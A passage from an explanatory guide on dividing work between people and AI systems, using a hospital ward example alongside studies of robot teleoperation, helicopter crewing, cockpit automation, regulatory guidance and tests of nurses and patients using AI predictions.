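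A path through the coloured table still doesn't show timing. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) criticises early-stage design methods as qualitative or static, and offers software that simulates how people and robots coordinate over time. The criticism applies to the table, where a nurse marked green at midnight is also marked green at half past six, the busiest time of the night. Analysts without a simulator can fill in separate tables for a normal night, a short-staffed night and an emergency.

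### A robot and a hose

The best-known application of coactive design is an entry in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013 as the first phase of a contest to develop robots for disaster response. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, and connect a hose to a spigot and open the valve. The teams attempted each task five times, with 30 minutes per attempt and a version they had not seen before each time. The network added a delay of at least half a second.

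DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage them to build autonomous robots. Johnson and colleagues accepted a penalty for using more data and designed for a robot and an operator working together. For the hose task, they rated both the robot and the operator on each step. The operator could do little to keep the robot balanced with a half-second delay, so the developers worked hard to make the robot walk reliably by itself. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator and hard for the robot, so they wrote no recognition software. Neither the robot nor the operator was fully reliable at positioning the robot's hand, so the design let either do it.

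The robot could not check its own grip, and its hand hid the hose from its camera. The team therefore built a three-dimensional model of the scene that the operator could view from any angle. They added a virtual hose, which the operator dragged into place to show the robot where the real one was. If the virtual hose drifted away from the real one, the operator could see that the robot had lost track of its position and could drag the virtual hose back. A virtual arm showed how the robot would reach for something and turned red if the position was out of reach.

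In the five hose runs, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and the older controls for individual joints for the other 1%. According to Johnson and colleagues, three of the five runs would have failed without the joint controls. Someone simplifying the interface might have removed them because they were used so rarely.

The team learned most from a failed attempt at automation. They recorded the movements for grasping and lifting the hose so that the robot could replay them as a script. This took away the operator's chance to check the grip, and the script often failed. Letting the operator step through the script and preview each movement did not help enough, because any error still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip a step. Of the 50 scripts the robot ran in the hose task, half needed no intervention. Eight failed,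 and the operator and robot recovered from all eight by other means.

Johnson and colleagues' team won with 52 of 60 points, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. Their robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so the team did not win by avoiding falls.

### How much the win proves

A lead of 13 points is impressive, but it is one result from one team. The winners may have had better programmers, more experience with walking robots or a more skilful operator. The method's inventors were also on the team, and presumably understood it better than people who learn it from their paper. Other teams may have divided the work similarly without drawing a table. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without coactive design, and claim only that the method makes the process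 repeatable and provides criteria for judging the result.

The records of the hose runs are more informative than the ranking. The eight recoveries and the rarely used joint controls suggest that it helps to keep more than one way of doing a step. The table encourages this, but the records don't show that a team needs the table to do it.

A controlled comparison would give many design teams the same brief, time and budget, have half use the interdependence table and half use only a task hierarchy, and then test the systems they built. The robotics challenge was not such a comparison, because each team chose its own method. A cheaper experiment could count how many of the requirements that later proved necessary each group had found on paper.

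Other organisations have taken up the method. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, from the US Naval Postgraduate School, adapts it to weapons that contain machine learning. Safety engineers usually inspect a weapon's code, but a learned model is hard to inspect this way. The adapted method instead examines what the person and the machine each have to observe, predict and direct in every interaction between them, and uses the results to identify safety-critical functions. This shows that people outside the original group find the table usable, but not that it leads to better or safer systems.

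### Measuring who helped whom

The table describes how team members could depend on each other, and a team that has built a system will also want to know whether they do. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, propose a formal measure based on a notation for planning in which each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different team members are interdependent if the earlier one supplies what the later one needs:

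add(*g*) ⊆ pre(*r*)

Here *g* is the giver's action, *r* is the receiver's later action, add(*g*) is the set of facts that *g* makes true, and pre(*r*) is the set of facts that *r* requires. When the ward's nurse enters a pulse for bed 3, the fact "the record contains a pulse for bed 3" becomes true. The software needs that fact to calculate a score.

Biswas and colleagues count an interdependence as constructive only if the object that changes hands contributes to the goal rather than just going back and forth. They applied the measure to a video game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for them to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. Either cook could make soup alone in one kitchen, but they had to cooperate in the other. After a pilot with five people, 31 students played with four kinds of AI agent that earlier researchers had trained to work with unfamiliar partners.

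In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the most successful agent, COLE, averaged 76.21 points with its human partners but only 1.89 constructive interdependences. At the game's usual 20 points per soup, this is about one useful handover for every two soups. When a student partner did something an agent could have built on, such as leaving an onion on the counter, the agent failed to follow up in 70% to 98% of cases, depending on the type of agent.

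The correlation between points and constructive interdependences was only 0.19 in this kitchen, against 0.81 in the kitchen that required cooperation. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a poor guide to teamwork when cooperation is optional. That conclusion is sound, but the higher correlation is less informative than it looks. In the second kitchen, COLE averaged 56.87 points and 11.37 constructive interdependences, or almost exactly four per soup. A soup needs three onions and a dish, so if each of these has to change hands, the two numbers must rise together.

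It is also unclear whether the missing cooperation hurt performance. In preliminary training runs, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive interdependences as well as for soup. The agents then cooperated more and scored about the same, which is useful for anyone who wants cooperative agents, but the extra handovers did not produce more soup. So a designer should not treat a high count as a goal in itself. The share of ignored offers is probably more useful, because a person who keeps preparing things for a partner that never uses them is wasting effort.

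The measure leaves out help that doesn't change a precondition, such as giving a warning or keeping out of someone's way. It would still show, from the ward's logs, whether anyone acts on the alerts. Patient outcomes might not show this, because if the nurse spots every failing patient unaided, outcomes will be good even if nobody ever acts on an alert.

### Ratings need dates

The colours in the table are judgements, so people with different interests may choose different ones. The company that sells the ward's software might rate it green for spotting slow changes, while a nurse who has dealt with its false alarms might choose orange. The team should first look for evidence on cells where analysts are split between yellow and orange, because they disagree about whether the work can go ahead at all without a supporter. A split between green and yellow matters less, because it concerns how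 useful a supporter would be.

Ratings also go out of date. The robotics team had to revise theirs during development, because the operator could not see the hose until somebody had built a video display. When the machine is an AI system, its abilities may change within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

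The October rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single colour for "research tasks" in the interdependence table would be wrong for both. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents the higher figure as a triumph, but monitoring would be yellow in the table because about one task in five still needs a person, and that person has to be able to tell which tasks those are.

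These are OpenAI's estimates for its own agents and work, so a hospital can't apply them to its software, but it can copy OpenAI in measuring the same tasks again after a few months. Each colour in the ward's table should come with a date, the software version, the operating conditions and the evidence. An entry might read: "Yellow. Missed 6 of 40 slow declines in last winter's records. Version 2.1, tested in March, normal staffing." The team would repeat the test after every update that could affect the result, and at fixed intervals in case the supplier changes something without notice.

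People's ratings also go out of date. A nurse who has let the software watch for slow changes for two years may have become worse at spotting them, and a new nurse may never have learned how. If the team updates only the software's column, it may keep counting on nurses for backup they can no longer provide.

When a rating changes, the requirements may have to change too. If the software improves from yellow to green at spotting slow changes, the nurse no longer needs to check every trend, and a display designed for that purpose becomes clutter. The nurse would still need to see how old the readings are.

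### Failures within an interaction

A colour shows how reliable a party is, but not what kinds of mistakes it makes or how they affect everyone else. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method for finding this out before anyone builds the system. Analysts draw the person's and the machine's activities in separate lanes, as on a workflow map, and mark each point where something passes between them. They check each point against a general list of possible failures, rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual work, and trace their causes backwards and their effects forwards through the diagram.

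Some of the questions concern the machine. How often are its outputs acceptable, and do the unacceptable ones follow a pattern? Does it always give the same output for the same input? Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? Does it report how certain its output is? Does its performance fall gradually or suddenly when a case is unlike those it was designed for? Other questions concern whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, uses it for something else, abuses it or ignores it.

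Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system that recommends a landing order. They based the scenario on an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. If the recommended order keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore the system or may follow a recommendation without understanding it. A remedy for one of these errors, such as urging controllers to trust the system more, could make the other worse.

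The method is more useful in practice than a general warning that AI can fail, because it ties each failure to a particular point in the work. But Larwood and colleagues do not report testing it, and they do not intend their list of failures to be complete. It is not yet clear whether using the method would reveal more problems than an experienced safety engineer would find without it.

On the ward, the question about small changes in the input reveals a problem that the colours would not show. Suppose the software sends an alert whenever a patient's score reaches 7. A patient whose score moves between 6 and 7 all night could set off a new alert every other hour, and the nurse might begin to dismiss alerts about that bed. With two thresholds, an alert could start at 7 and end only when the score falls to 5, so the nurse would get one alert instead of several. But the phone would then show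 an active alert beside a score of 6. A nurse who knew only about the first threshold might think the software had frozen, so the display would also have to show the score at which the alert will end.

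## Combining the analyses to decide who does what

The interdependence table for the example ward led to requirements for two arrangements, one in which the nurse judges whether a patient is deteriorating and one in which the software does, but it didn't determine which the hospital should choose. To decide, a team has to combine the results of all the analyses and compare complete divisions of work under the same operating conditions. In some industries, the team also has to show a regulator how it reached the decision.

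### Crewing the Army's reconnaissance helicopter

The US Army's existing helicopters have two pilots, one who flies and one who manages everything else. The Army wanted to be able to fly its planned Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft with two pilots, one or none, depending on the mission. With nobody aboard, operators on the ground or in another aircraft would control it.

Ernst, Militello and Roth developed a method called integrated cognitive analysis for choosing between such options, and applied it to an attack mission. Three foundational activities lead to design concepts, and three evaluative activities refine them. Sushereba and colleagues, from the same team, describe products that fit the six activities roughly as follows:

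| Activity | What the team produced |
|---|---|
| *Foundational:* represent the future setting | Descriptions of the future battlefield and four core missions, from Army doctrine and interviews |
| Identify cognitive requirements | A list of what crews must notice, judge and decide, from pilots' accounts of difficult incidents |
| Identify the demands of the future setting | An abstraction hierarchy and contextual activity templates |
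| *Evaluative:* explore interdependence | An analysis of who would rely on whom |
| Model and simulate | IMPRINT models of workload in present and future attack missions |
| Analyse the trade-offs | A framework for comparing crews, for use in a workshop lasting several days |

Each product shaped later ones. The team showed its mission descriptions to experts and programme leaders first, since a mistake there would have carried through to everything else. The pilots' accounts informed the hierarchy, the templates and the interdependence analysis. The team then put together sample crews to give experts something definite to criticise. In the workshop, the experts would weigh the options, recommend crews, and identify each crew's risks and the technology it would need.

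Even if sensors took all the measurements on the ward, the workload model would still have to include bedside visits, because somebody has to notice changes like the one in the nurse's story about the silent patient in bed 6.

One weakness is that the same experienced pilot helped the team build both the hierarchy and the workload models. Any misconception the pilot had could have entered both, so agreement between them does not independently confirm either.

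The order of the activities also changed. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (Ernst, Roth and colleagues, 2019) listed five activities, starting with the analysis of trade-offs. The later version puts that analysis last, presumably because people can't weigh options sensibly until they know what the work requires and who would depend on whom.

### What the crewing studies found

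In 2020 the team spent five months on a separate question for the Army, whether crews of the reconnaissance helicopter and a larger assault aircraft would be overloaded. Ernst and colleagues identified seven features of the new aircraft that would change the crew's workload, such as working with drones launched in flight, combining data from many sensors and supervising several levels of autonomy. They concluded that the Army, which paid for the study, was "on track" to keep overload from compromising missions. This forecast depended on planned research delivering the expected technology and on crews adapting their tactics.

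C4ISRNET's *Future Army recon helicopter will still need pilots, study finds* (2023) reports on a MITRE study of flying with no pilot. The study found that full autonomy would fail to perform more than three quarters of the studied tasks faithfully by 2030, and that the outlook for 2040 was not much better. It identified at least ten high-risk and 18 medium-risk obstacles. The headline overstates the finding, which counts against full autonomy but does not rule out a crew operating the helicopter from the ground. The forecast also predates most of the recent progress in AI, so the 2040 estimate deserves little weight.

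According to *Crewing Configuration for Single Pilot Operations*, many of the second pilot's functions on an airliner are checking and monitoring, which someone or something else has to do if there is only one pilot.

The Army cancelled the reconnaissance helicopter in February 2024. C4ISRNET reports that the Army planned to replace it with mostly unmanned systems. No crew will fly the helicopter, so nobody can compare the predicted workload with the real one. Nobody knows, either, whether integrated cognitive analysis would have led to a better crew than a simpler method. Even if the helicopter had succeeded, answering that would have required a rival design for comparison. The Army kept the assault aircraft, so it can still test some of the workload predictions. Much of the work on missions and cognitive requirements should also remain useful, because remote crews will face many of the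 same decisions.

### Measuring a division of work in simulation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, engineers at Georgia Tech, proposed five requirements for any function allocation. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it is assigned, and to handle all of them together under realistic conditions. The teamwork created by the division of work must be reasonable. The division must also suit the way the work unfolds over time, and it should result from a deliberate decision early in the design, before anyone builds the technology.

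These requirements do not give designers a way to rank two acceptable options. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* therefore proposes measures for eight known problems, four of which are especially useful for comparing designs. One is workload. The other three are as follows:

- A mismatch of authority and responsibility occurs when a machine carries out a function but a person has to answer for the result.
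- Interruptions are the occasions when the machine breaks into someone's work.
- Coherence is the share of functions that belong entirely to one party, so that each has a role that makes sense as a whole.

Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* reports a test of such measures in a project that Pritchett began. The researchers simulated a Boeing 747-400 descending into Los Angeles with four divisions of work. In the highly automated version, air traffic control's instructions go straight to the flight computer, while in the mostly automated one, the pilot enters them. In the mixed version, the pilot manages height and speed while the computer follows the route. In the mostly manual one, the pilot sets every target for the autopilot.

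Each version completed 90 simulated flights. The scenarios included a normal descent, a late instruction to descend, a change of route and an unexpected tailwind. The simulated pilot also varied in how far ahead it looked and how many tasks it could handle at once.

| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight, with no limit on simultaneous tasks | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
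| Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions to checklists and briefings per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Coherence (share of 21 functions) | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |

The mixed version demanded the most actions because the pilot had to operate the controls for height and speed and also monitor the computer's handling of the route. Automation mainly replaced operating the controls with monitoring the computer. The highly automated version needed fewer actions than the mostly manual one, but neither that difference nor the difference in the time they took was statistically significant.

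When the researchers limited how many tasks the simulated pilot could handle at once, the pilot dropped or delayed monitoring first. A design that relies on a busy person to catch the machine's errors may therefore lose that protection when it is most needed. The researchers had given monitoring a low priority in their model, so the result illustrates the danger but doesn't show how real pilots behave.

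No version was best in every scenario. After a late instruction to descend, the two more automated versions were more than 400 feet off the planned path for 43% to 49% longer than the others, because the flight computer limited how steeply the aircraft could descend. In the tailwind scenario, the more manual versions were off the path for longer, because the pilot corrected for the wind only from time to time, while the computer did so continuously. A team that simulated only one of these conditions would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

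The interruption figures depend heavily on the model. Most of the difference came from one warning about excess speed, so a simulated pilot that controlled speed better would have changed the ranking. The measures are better for finding why two designs differ than for predicting how many interruptions a real pilot will get.

### Three arrangements for the ward

The same measures can be applied to the ward without a simulator. The figures below are invented and describe a busy hour with three alerts, when the hospital wants readings from every patient each hour:

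| | Nurse measures and judges | Nurse measures, software judges | Sensors measure, nurse judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring, or visiting patients and checking sensors | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Medicines | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Answering alerts, or supplying what the software needs | 12 minutes | 9 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total with eight patients | 62 minutes (103%) | 59 minutes (98%) | 38 minutes (63%) |
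| Total with twelve patients, if everything grows in proportion | 93 minutes (155%) | 89 minutes (148%) | 57 minutes (95%) |
| Functions a machine performs but the nurse answers for | Scoring | Scoring, judging, calling the doctor | Measuring, scoring |
| Interruptions | 3 | 3 | 4, including a sensor fault |

Having the software make the judgement saves only three minutes, because the nurse still has to go to the bedside for fresh readings, and it would make the nurse accountable for two more functions. Having sensors take the readings saves 24 minutes, because measuring takes up most of the nurse's time. A hospital that began by asking what AI can do would probably have automated the judgement instead.

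Adding the measures into one score would be a mistake, because a low workload could hide a dangerous mismatch. The team can instead set limits before looking at the results. Suppose it requires that the nurse's listed work not exceed 80% of any hour, and that the nurse be able to check anything they are responsible for. Only the sensors meet the workload limit on a normal night, and they meet the second condition only if the nurse can compare a doubtful reading with a manual one. On a short-staffed night all three arrangements fail, so the hospital also needs a second person it can call on, whatever it buys.

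### Matching machine abilities to tasks

A quicker approach is to measure what a machine can do and compare that with what a task demands. The Fitts list based this comparison on general statements about people and machines, while Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) base it on data in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*.

Prunty and colleagues gave six Google and OpenAI models about 19,500 test questions. Two language models had rated how much memory, language, planning and other abilities each question demanded. The researchers used each model's right and wrong answers to estimate how great a demand it could meet on eight combined abilities. Separately, 410 employees in six fields chose the five most important activities in their jobs. For each activity, they picked five essential abilities and divided 100 points among them.

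The suitability score *S* combines the two sets of results:

log *S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *w* is an ability's share of the points for an activity, and *c* is the model's level of that ability on a logarithmic scale. Averaged over the six models, *c* was 5.59 for factual knowledge, 4.02 for language, 1.99 for planning and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of view).

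Suppose an activity's weights are 40% knowledge, 30% language and 30% planning. The score is 0.4 × 5.59 + 0.3 × 4.02 + 0.3 × 1.99 = 4.04. If the activity needs object permanence instead of planning, the score falls only to 3.53, even though the models are very weak at it. Under a weakest-link rule, the score would fall to 0.29, the models' score for object permanence. Prunty and colleagues let users choose how much strengths can offset weaknesses, so a team has to decide this before it can interpret a score.

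Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other models changed little between activities. Nearly every activity drew on the same core of planning, knowledge, memory and language. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which model to try than for choosing which tasks to give it. Once the researchers considered each activity's importance, research, administration and data analysis came out as the most promising candidates.

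The approach has two advantages over the Fitts list. A company can update the models' profiles without asking its staff again, and the questionnaire takes each employee about 30 minutes. One company in the study contributed 35 usable responses, which took less than 18 hours of staff time in total.

But the scores measure how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task requires, so they do not give the probability that a model will succeed. The tests were mostly text, and the models worked without the tools and external memory that AI agents have. Prunty and colleagues also had to leave out two abilities, attention with impulse control and remembering to do something later, because the language models did not agree on how much of each a question required. A nurse needs both abilities when interrupting a round of measurements to answer an alert.

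They also have no profiles of people yet, though they propose to create them with the same kind of tests. This gap dates back to at least 1985, when a review cited by Jamieson and Skraaning found a "general weakness of applicability" in function allocation methods, which presumed that data on human performance would exist.

Even complete profiles of people and machines would leave out how they depend on each other. On the ward, a model with excellent medical knowledge might score well for judging deterioration. But its profile would not show that the midnight readings are on a sheet of paper in the nurse's pocket, who has the authority to prescribe, or whether the nurse has time to check the model's answer. Prunty and colleagues reasonably present the scores as a way to find candidates for a trial. A hospital could use them to shortlist software before starting the slower analyses.

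### What regulators and buyers ask to see

In some industries these analyses are part of getting a design approved. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use the NUREG-0711 review model to assess how a nuclear plant's designers have dealt with human factors. Its 2012 revision has twelve elements. After planning the human factors programme, applicants review operating experience, analyse and allocate functions, analyse tasks, determine staffing, and identify the human actions most important to safety. They then design the interfaces, procedures and training, test the result, put it into operation and monitor how people perform.

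Under NUREG-0711, a reviewer asks for a documented method of function allocation and the technical basis for each decision. The applicant also has to consider people's duty to monitor automatic functions and take over when those functions fail, and describe each person's role as a whole. These criteria address the mismatch and coherence problems that the Georgia Tech researchers measured. NUREG-0711 is guidance, so an applicant can propose another way to meet the regulations.

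The guidance leaves the choice of method largely to the applicant, and researchers are still looking for good methods. *Function Allocation* (2025), from Idaho National Laboratory, reports the first results of a literature review meant to find techniques suited to modern technology. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines what earlier approaches imply for automation in new nuclear plants.

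The US military's standard for human engineering, MIL-STD-46855A, applies when a contract calls for it. The contractor starts from the mission, identifies the functions needed and allocates them to people, equipment and software. The contractor then analyzes tasks and workload. For each critical task, the contractor records the information the person needs, the information available, the decision, the action, the feedback and any interaction with other crew members.

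Both documents put allocation before task analysis, whereas integrated cognitive analysis puts the study of cognitive demands before allocation. Designers are expected to revisit the allocation when later analyses reveal a problem, which narrows the difference. But designers who follow the printed order only once will allocate the work before they understand it.

Buyers can use human readiness levels, which a US standard defined in 2021, to check how far this work has progressed. The scale runs from 1 to 9, like the one engineers use for the maturity of technology. At level 4, developers have completed modelling, tests of parts of the task and comparisons of design options. Level 6 requires a demonstration in a realistic simulator or the real environment, and level 9 requires successful use in operation. The crew concepts for the cancelled helicopter had probably not got past level 4.

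European aviation rules are less settled. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguished AI that assists people (level 1) from human-AI teaming (level 2). Level 2 includes cooperation, in which the AI system carries out tasks assigned in advance, and collaboration, in which people and the system work out a shared approach as they go. The agency asks applicants to document how tasks are divided between the system and its users, and the conditions in which the system will operate. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover both levels. Developers can use the guidance and the proposals to see what evidence to start collecting, although neither is binding in the way adopted rules are.

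A reviewer of the ward's design would want similar evidence. The team should be able to show which alternatives it rejected and why, where each rating came from, how much time the nurse spends monitoring, and who does what when the software stops. It should also be able to trace a requirement, such as displaying the age of a reading, to the observation or interview behind it.

### When the software changes every month

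Developers may object that software will have changed several times before anyone finishes such a sequence, and the helicopter work gives them some support. The team described the future missions in 2018, published its first version of the method in 2019 and completed the workload study in 2020. Roth, Klein and colleagues were still working on how to evaluate new equipment for Army pilots in March 2022 (*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, 2022). Those four years covered several projects, so one pass should not take that long, but the workload study alone took five months.

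Most teams can do much less than the whole sequence. In a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Drake (2022) combined interdependence analysis with systems modelling to study a Marine Corps aircraft that would launch drones. A partial domain map and a few interviews can likewise be enough for a hospital.

The PRODEC method, from the French engineer Guy Boy and colleagues, saves time by alternating between analysis and prototyping. Experienced people first describe how the work unfolds (the "procedural" part of the name). Designers turn these accounts into a "declarative" description of the people, machines, functions and resources involved. They then build a simple prototype, watch people use it in simulation and revise both descriptions. Boy and colleagues have applied the method to digital assistants for fighter pilots. It suits fast-moving software mainly because people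 react to something they can use, so designers discover unexpected functions early. However, the first prototype may fix the division of work before anyone has considered an alternative.

The objection also assumes that a change in the software makes all the analyses out of date. But the work usually changes more slowly than the software, as in the Thai clinics, and Prunty and colleagues make the same point about the demands of work in general. How much a team has to repeat depends on what has changed:

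| Change | What to redo | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same role | The software's ratings, its failure patterns and the time people spend checking it | The domain map, the goals and the cues behind people's judgements |
| Software moves from advising to acting | Interdependence, workload, authority, and the tasks of supervising and taking over | The purposes and most physical constraints |
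| New source of data, such as bedside sensors | The workflow map, the affected tasks and the workload profile | The purposes and the doctor's authority to prescribe |
| Fewer nurses or more patients | Operating conditions, workload and who is free to help | The software's accuracy on the same kind of data |

Even the smallest set of checks takes a lot of time when it is repeated often. Suppose the ward's first analysis takes 150 hours and a check after a new model takes ten. Monthly updates would then require 120 hours of checks a year, almost as much as the original analysis, while quarterly updates would require 40. The hospital can ask its supplier to keep each version unchanged for three months and to announce what will change in the next one. Security fixes can't always wait that long, so the team also needs a short set of recorded cases that it can run through the software in a day.

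## Testing the team under realistic conditions

The example ward's design team used the analyses to predict that bedside sensors would cut the listed work in a busy hour from 62 minutes to 38, and that the nurse will catch some of the slow declines that the software misses. Either prediction could be wrong, because the team made them before the nurse and the software had worked together. Testing the nurse and the software separately would not establish whether the predictions are right, as an experiment with medical chatbots showed.

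### Good models, poor results

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors. In one, a student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they suspected and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

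Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but named relevant conditions less often.

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. People then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34% of the suggested conditions were relevant, and participants' final answers were hardly better, at 39%.

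Tests without human users did not predict these failures. In several scenarios, models scored above 80% on related exam questions while people using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

The comparison favors the models working alone, since they received a doctor's complete description of the case, which few patients could write. It therefore measures what gets lost between patient and model, and doesn't show that patients could be left out. The participants also had to imagine their symptoms. Someone with a real headache can answer questions that the scenario did not cover, and has more reason to try to answer them well.

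Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. Most newer tests have had no human participants. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues report 960 responses from a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test made the chatbot pick one of four letters and kept it from asking clarifying questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with both exam-style questions and messages like those a patient might write.

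The objection is fair, but a message that imitates a patient's style still doesn't come from a patient. Neither test repeats the Oxford experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gap better models have closed. A model that asks good questions could recover many of the missing symptoms, but people might still not follow its advice.

### Building scenarios from the analyses

In their guidance on testing equipment for Army pilots, Roth and colleagues recommend deciding what the test has to answer before designing the study, its scenarios and its measures. The scenarios should be realistic and include unusual cases near the limits of the technology or the person. The earlier analyses have already found many of these cases:

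| Source | What it contributes | Event in the ward's test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow map | Interruptions and timing | An alert about bed 3 arrives while the nurse is helping the patient in bed 7, and rests on readings entered 25 minutes late |
| Domain map | Disturbances | The software stops at two in the morning and the phone goes quiet |
| Task analysis | Difficult decisions | The patient in bed 6 has a low score but has stopped talking |
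| Workload profile | Peaks | Three alerts arrive during an hourly round |
| Interdependence table | Relationships to strain | The software misses a slow fall in blood pressure that the nurse is expected to catch |

Before each run, the testers write down what they expect to happen. For example, they might expect the nurse to notice within 15 minutes that the software has stopped, because the phone shows the time of the last score. Without a written prediction, they could easily decide afterwards that a 40-minute delay was acceptable.

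The team learns more by running the five events separately first, then combining those that the analyses suggest will make each other worse. If all five happened in one night and the nurse overlooked bed 6, nobody could tell whether the alerts, the failed software or the cue itself caused it.

### Nurses with accurate and misleading predictions

Scenarios also have to vary how well the machine performs. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, have worked since 2020 on joint activity testing, which measures how well people perform when the machine's output is good, mediocre and poor. They describe a large experiment of this kind in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

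In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case came with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details. Participants worked under four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and both the prediction and the annotations.

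Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to a prediction made no significant difference.

A loss of more than 100% is possible because the score apparently measures how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of four points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would mean they were more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

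When the algorithm gave a misleading prediction, participants got cases wrong that nurses found easy on their own. Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would have suggested a good team, because the algorithm struggled with some of these easy cases. Follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The display may have contributed, since it showed the prediction as a solid red bar that, in Rayo's words, "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have done less harm, and a designer could test this.

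An average would hide the harm from misleading predictions. Suppose predictions were highly misleading for one patient in 20 and highly accurate for the rest. Using the middle of each range, we would still find an average improvement in performance of 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108 ≈ 52%. Average performance would get worse only if more than about 36% of predictions were misleading.

The exact percentages will not carry over to a working ward. Nearly all the participants were students, and they could not examine the patient at the bedside. The largest losses also came from the most misleading predictions, which may be rare in practice. But practicing physicians can have the same problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with the help of a language model. The invitation did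 not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on false answers.

Morey, Rayo and Woods derive three rules for testing. First, evaluators should test the AI system together with people. Second, they should use a range of hard cases in which the AI system excels, struggles and fails, and examine these separately. Third, evaluations should help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. Patching each failure that a test reveals is not enough, because every test misses some failures and a patch can introduce new ones.

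### The ward's grid

Applied to the ward, the first two rules lead to a grid of software performance against workload. In this invented test, 20 nurses judge one patient in each cell. They work in a simulated hour with either one alert or three, and the last column shows how they do on comparable patients without the software:

| Nurses who judge the patient correctly | Software right | Software wrong | No software |
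|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| High load | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

If the software is wrong about one patient in 20 and the nurse's workload is high a tenth of the time, the software raises the overall share of correct judgements from about 84% to 93%. But when the nurse is busy and the software is wrong, using it lowers the share from 70% to 30%, and a manager deciding whether to buy it would not see this in the overall figures.

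If errors and busy periods were unrelated, only one judgement in 200 would fall in that cell. They are probably related on the ward, because a busy nurse enters readings late and late readings make the score less accurate. The silent trial described below can show how often they coincide. A fuller grid would also include mediocre performance, such as a score of 5 for a patient who should have scored 7.

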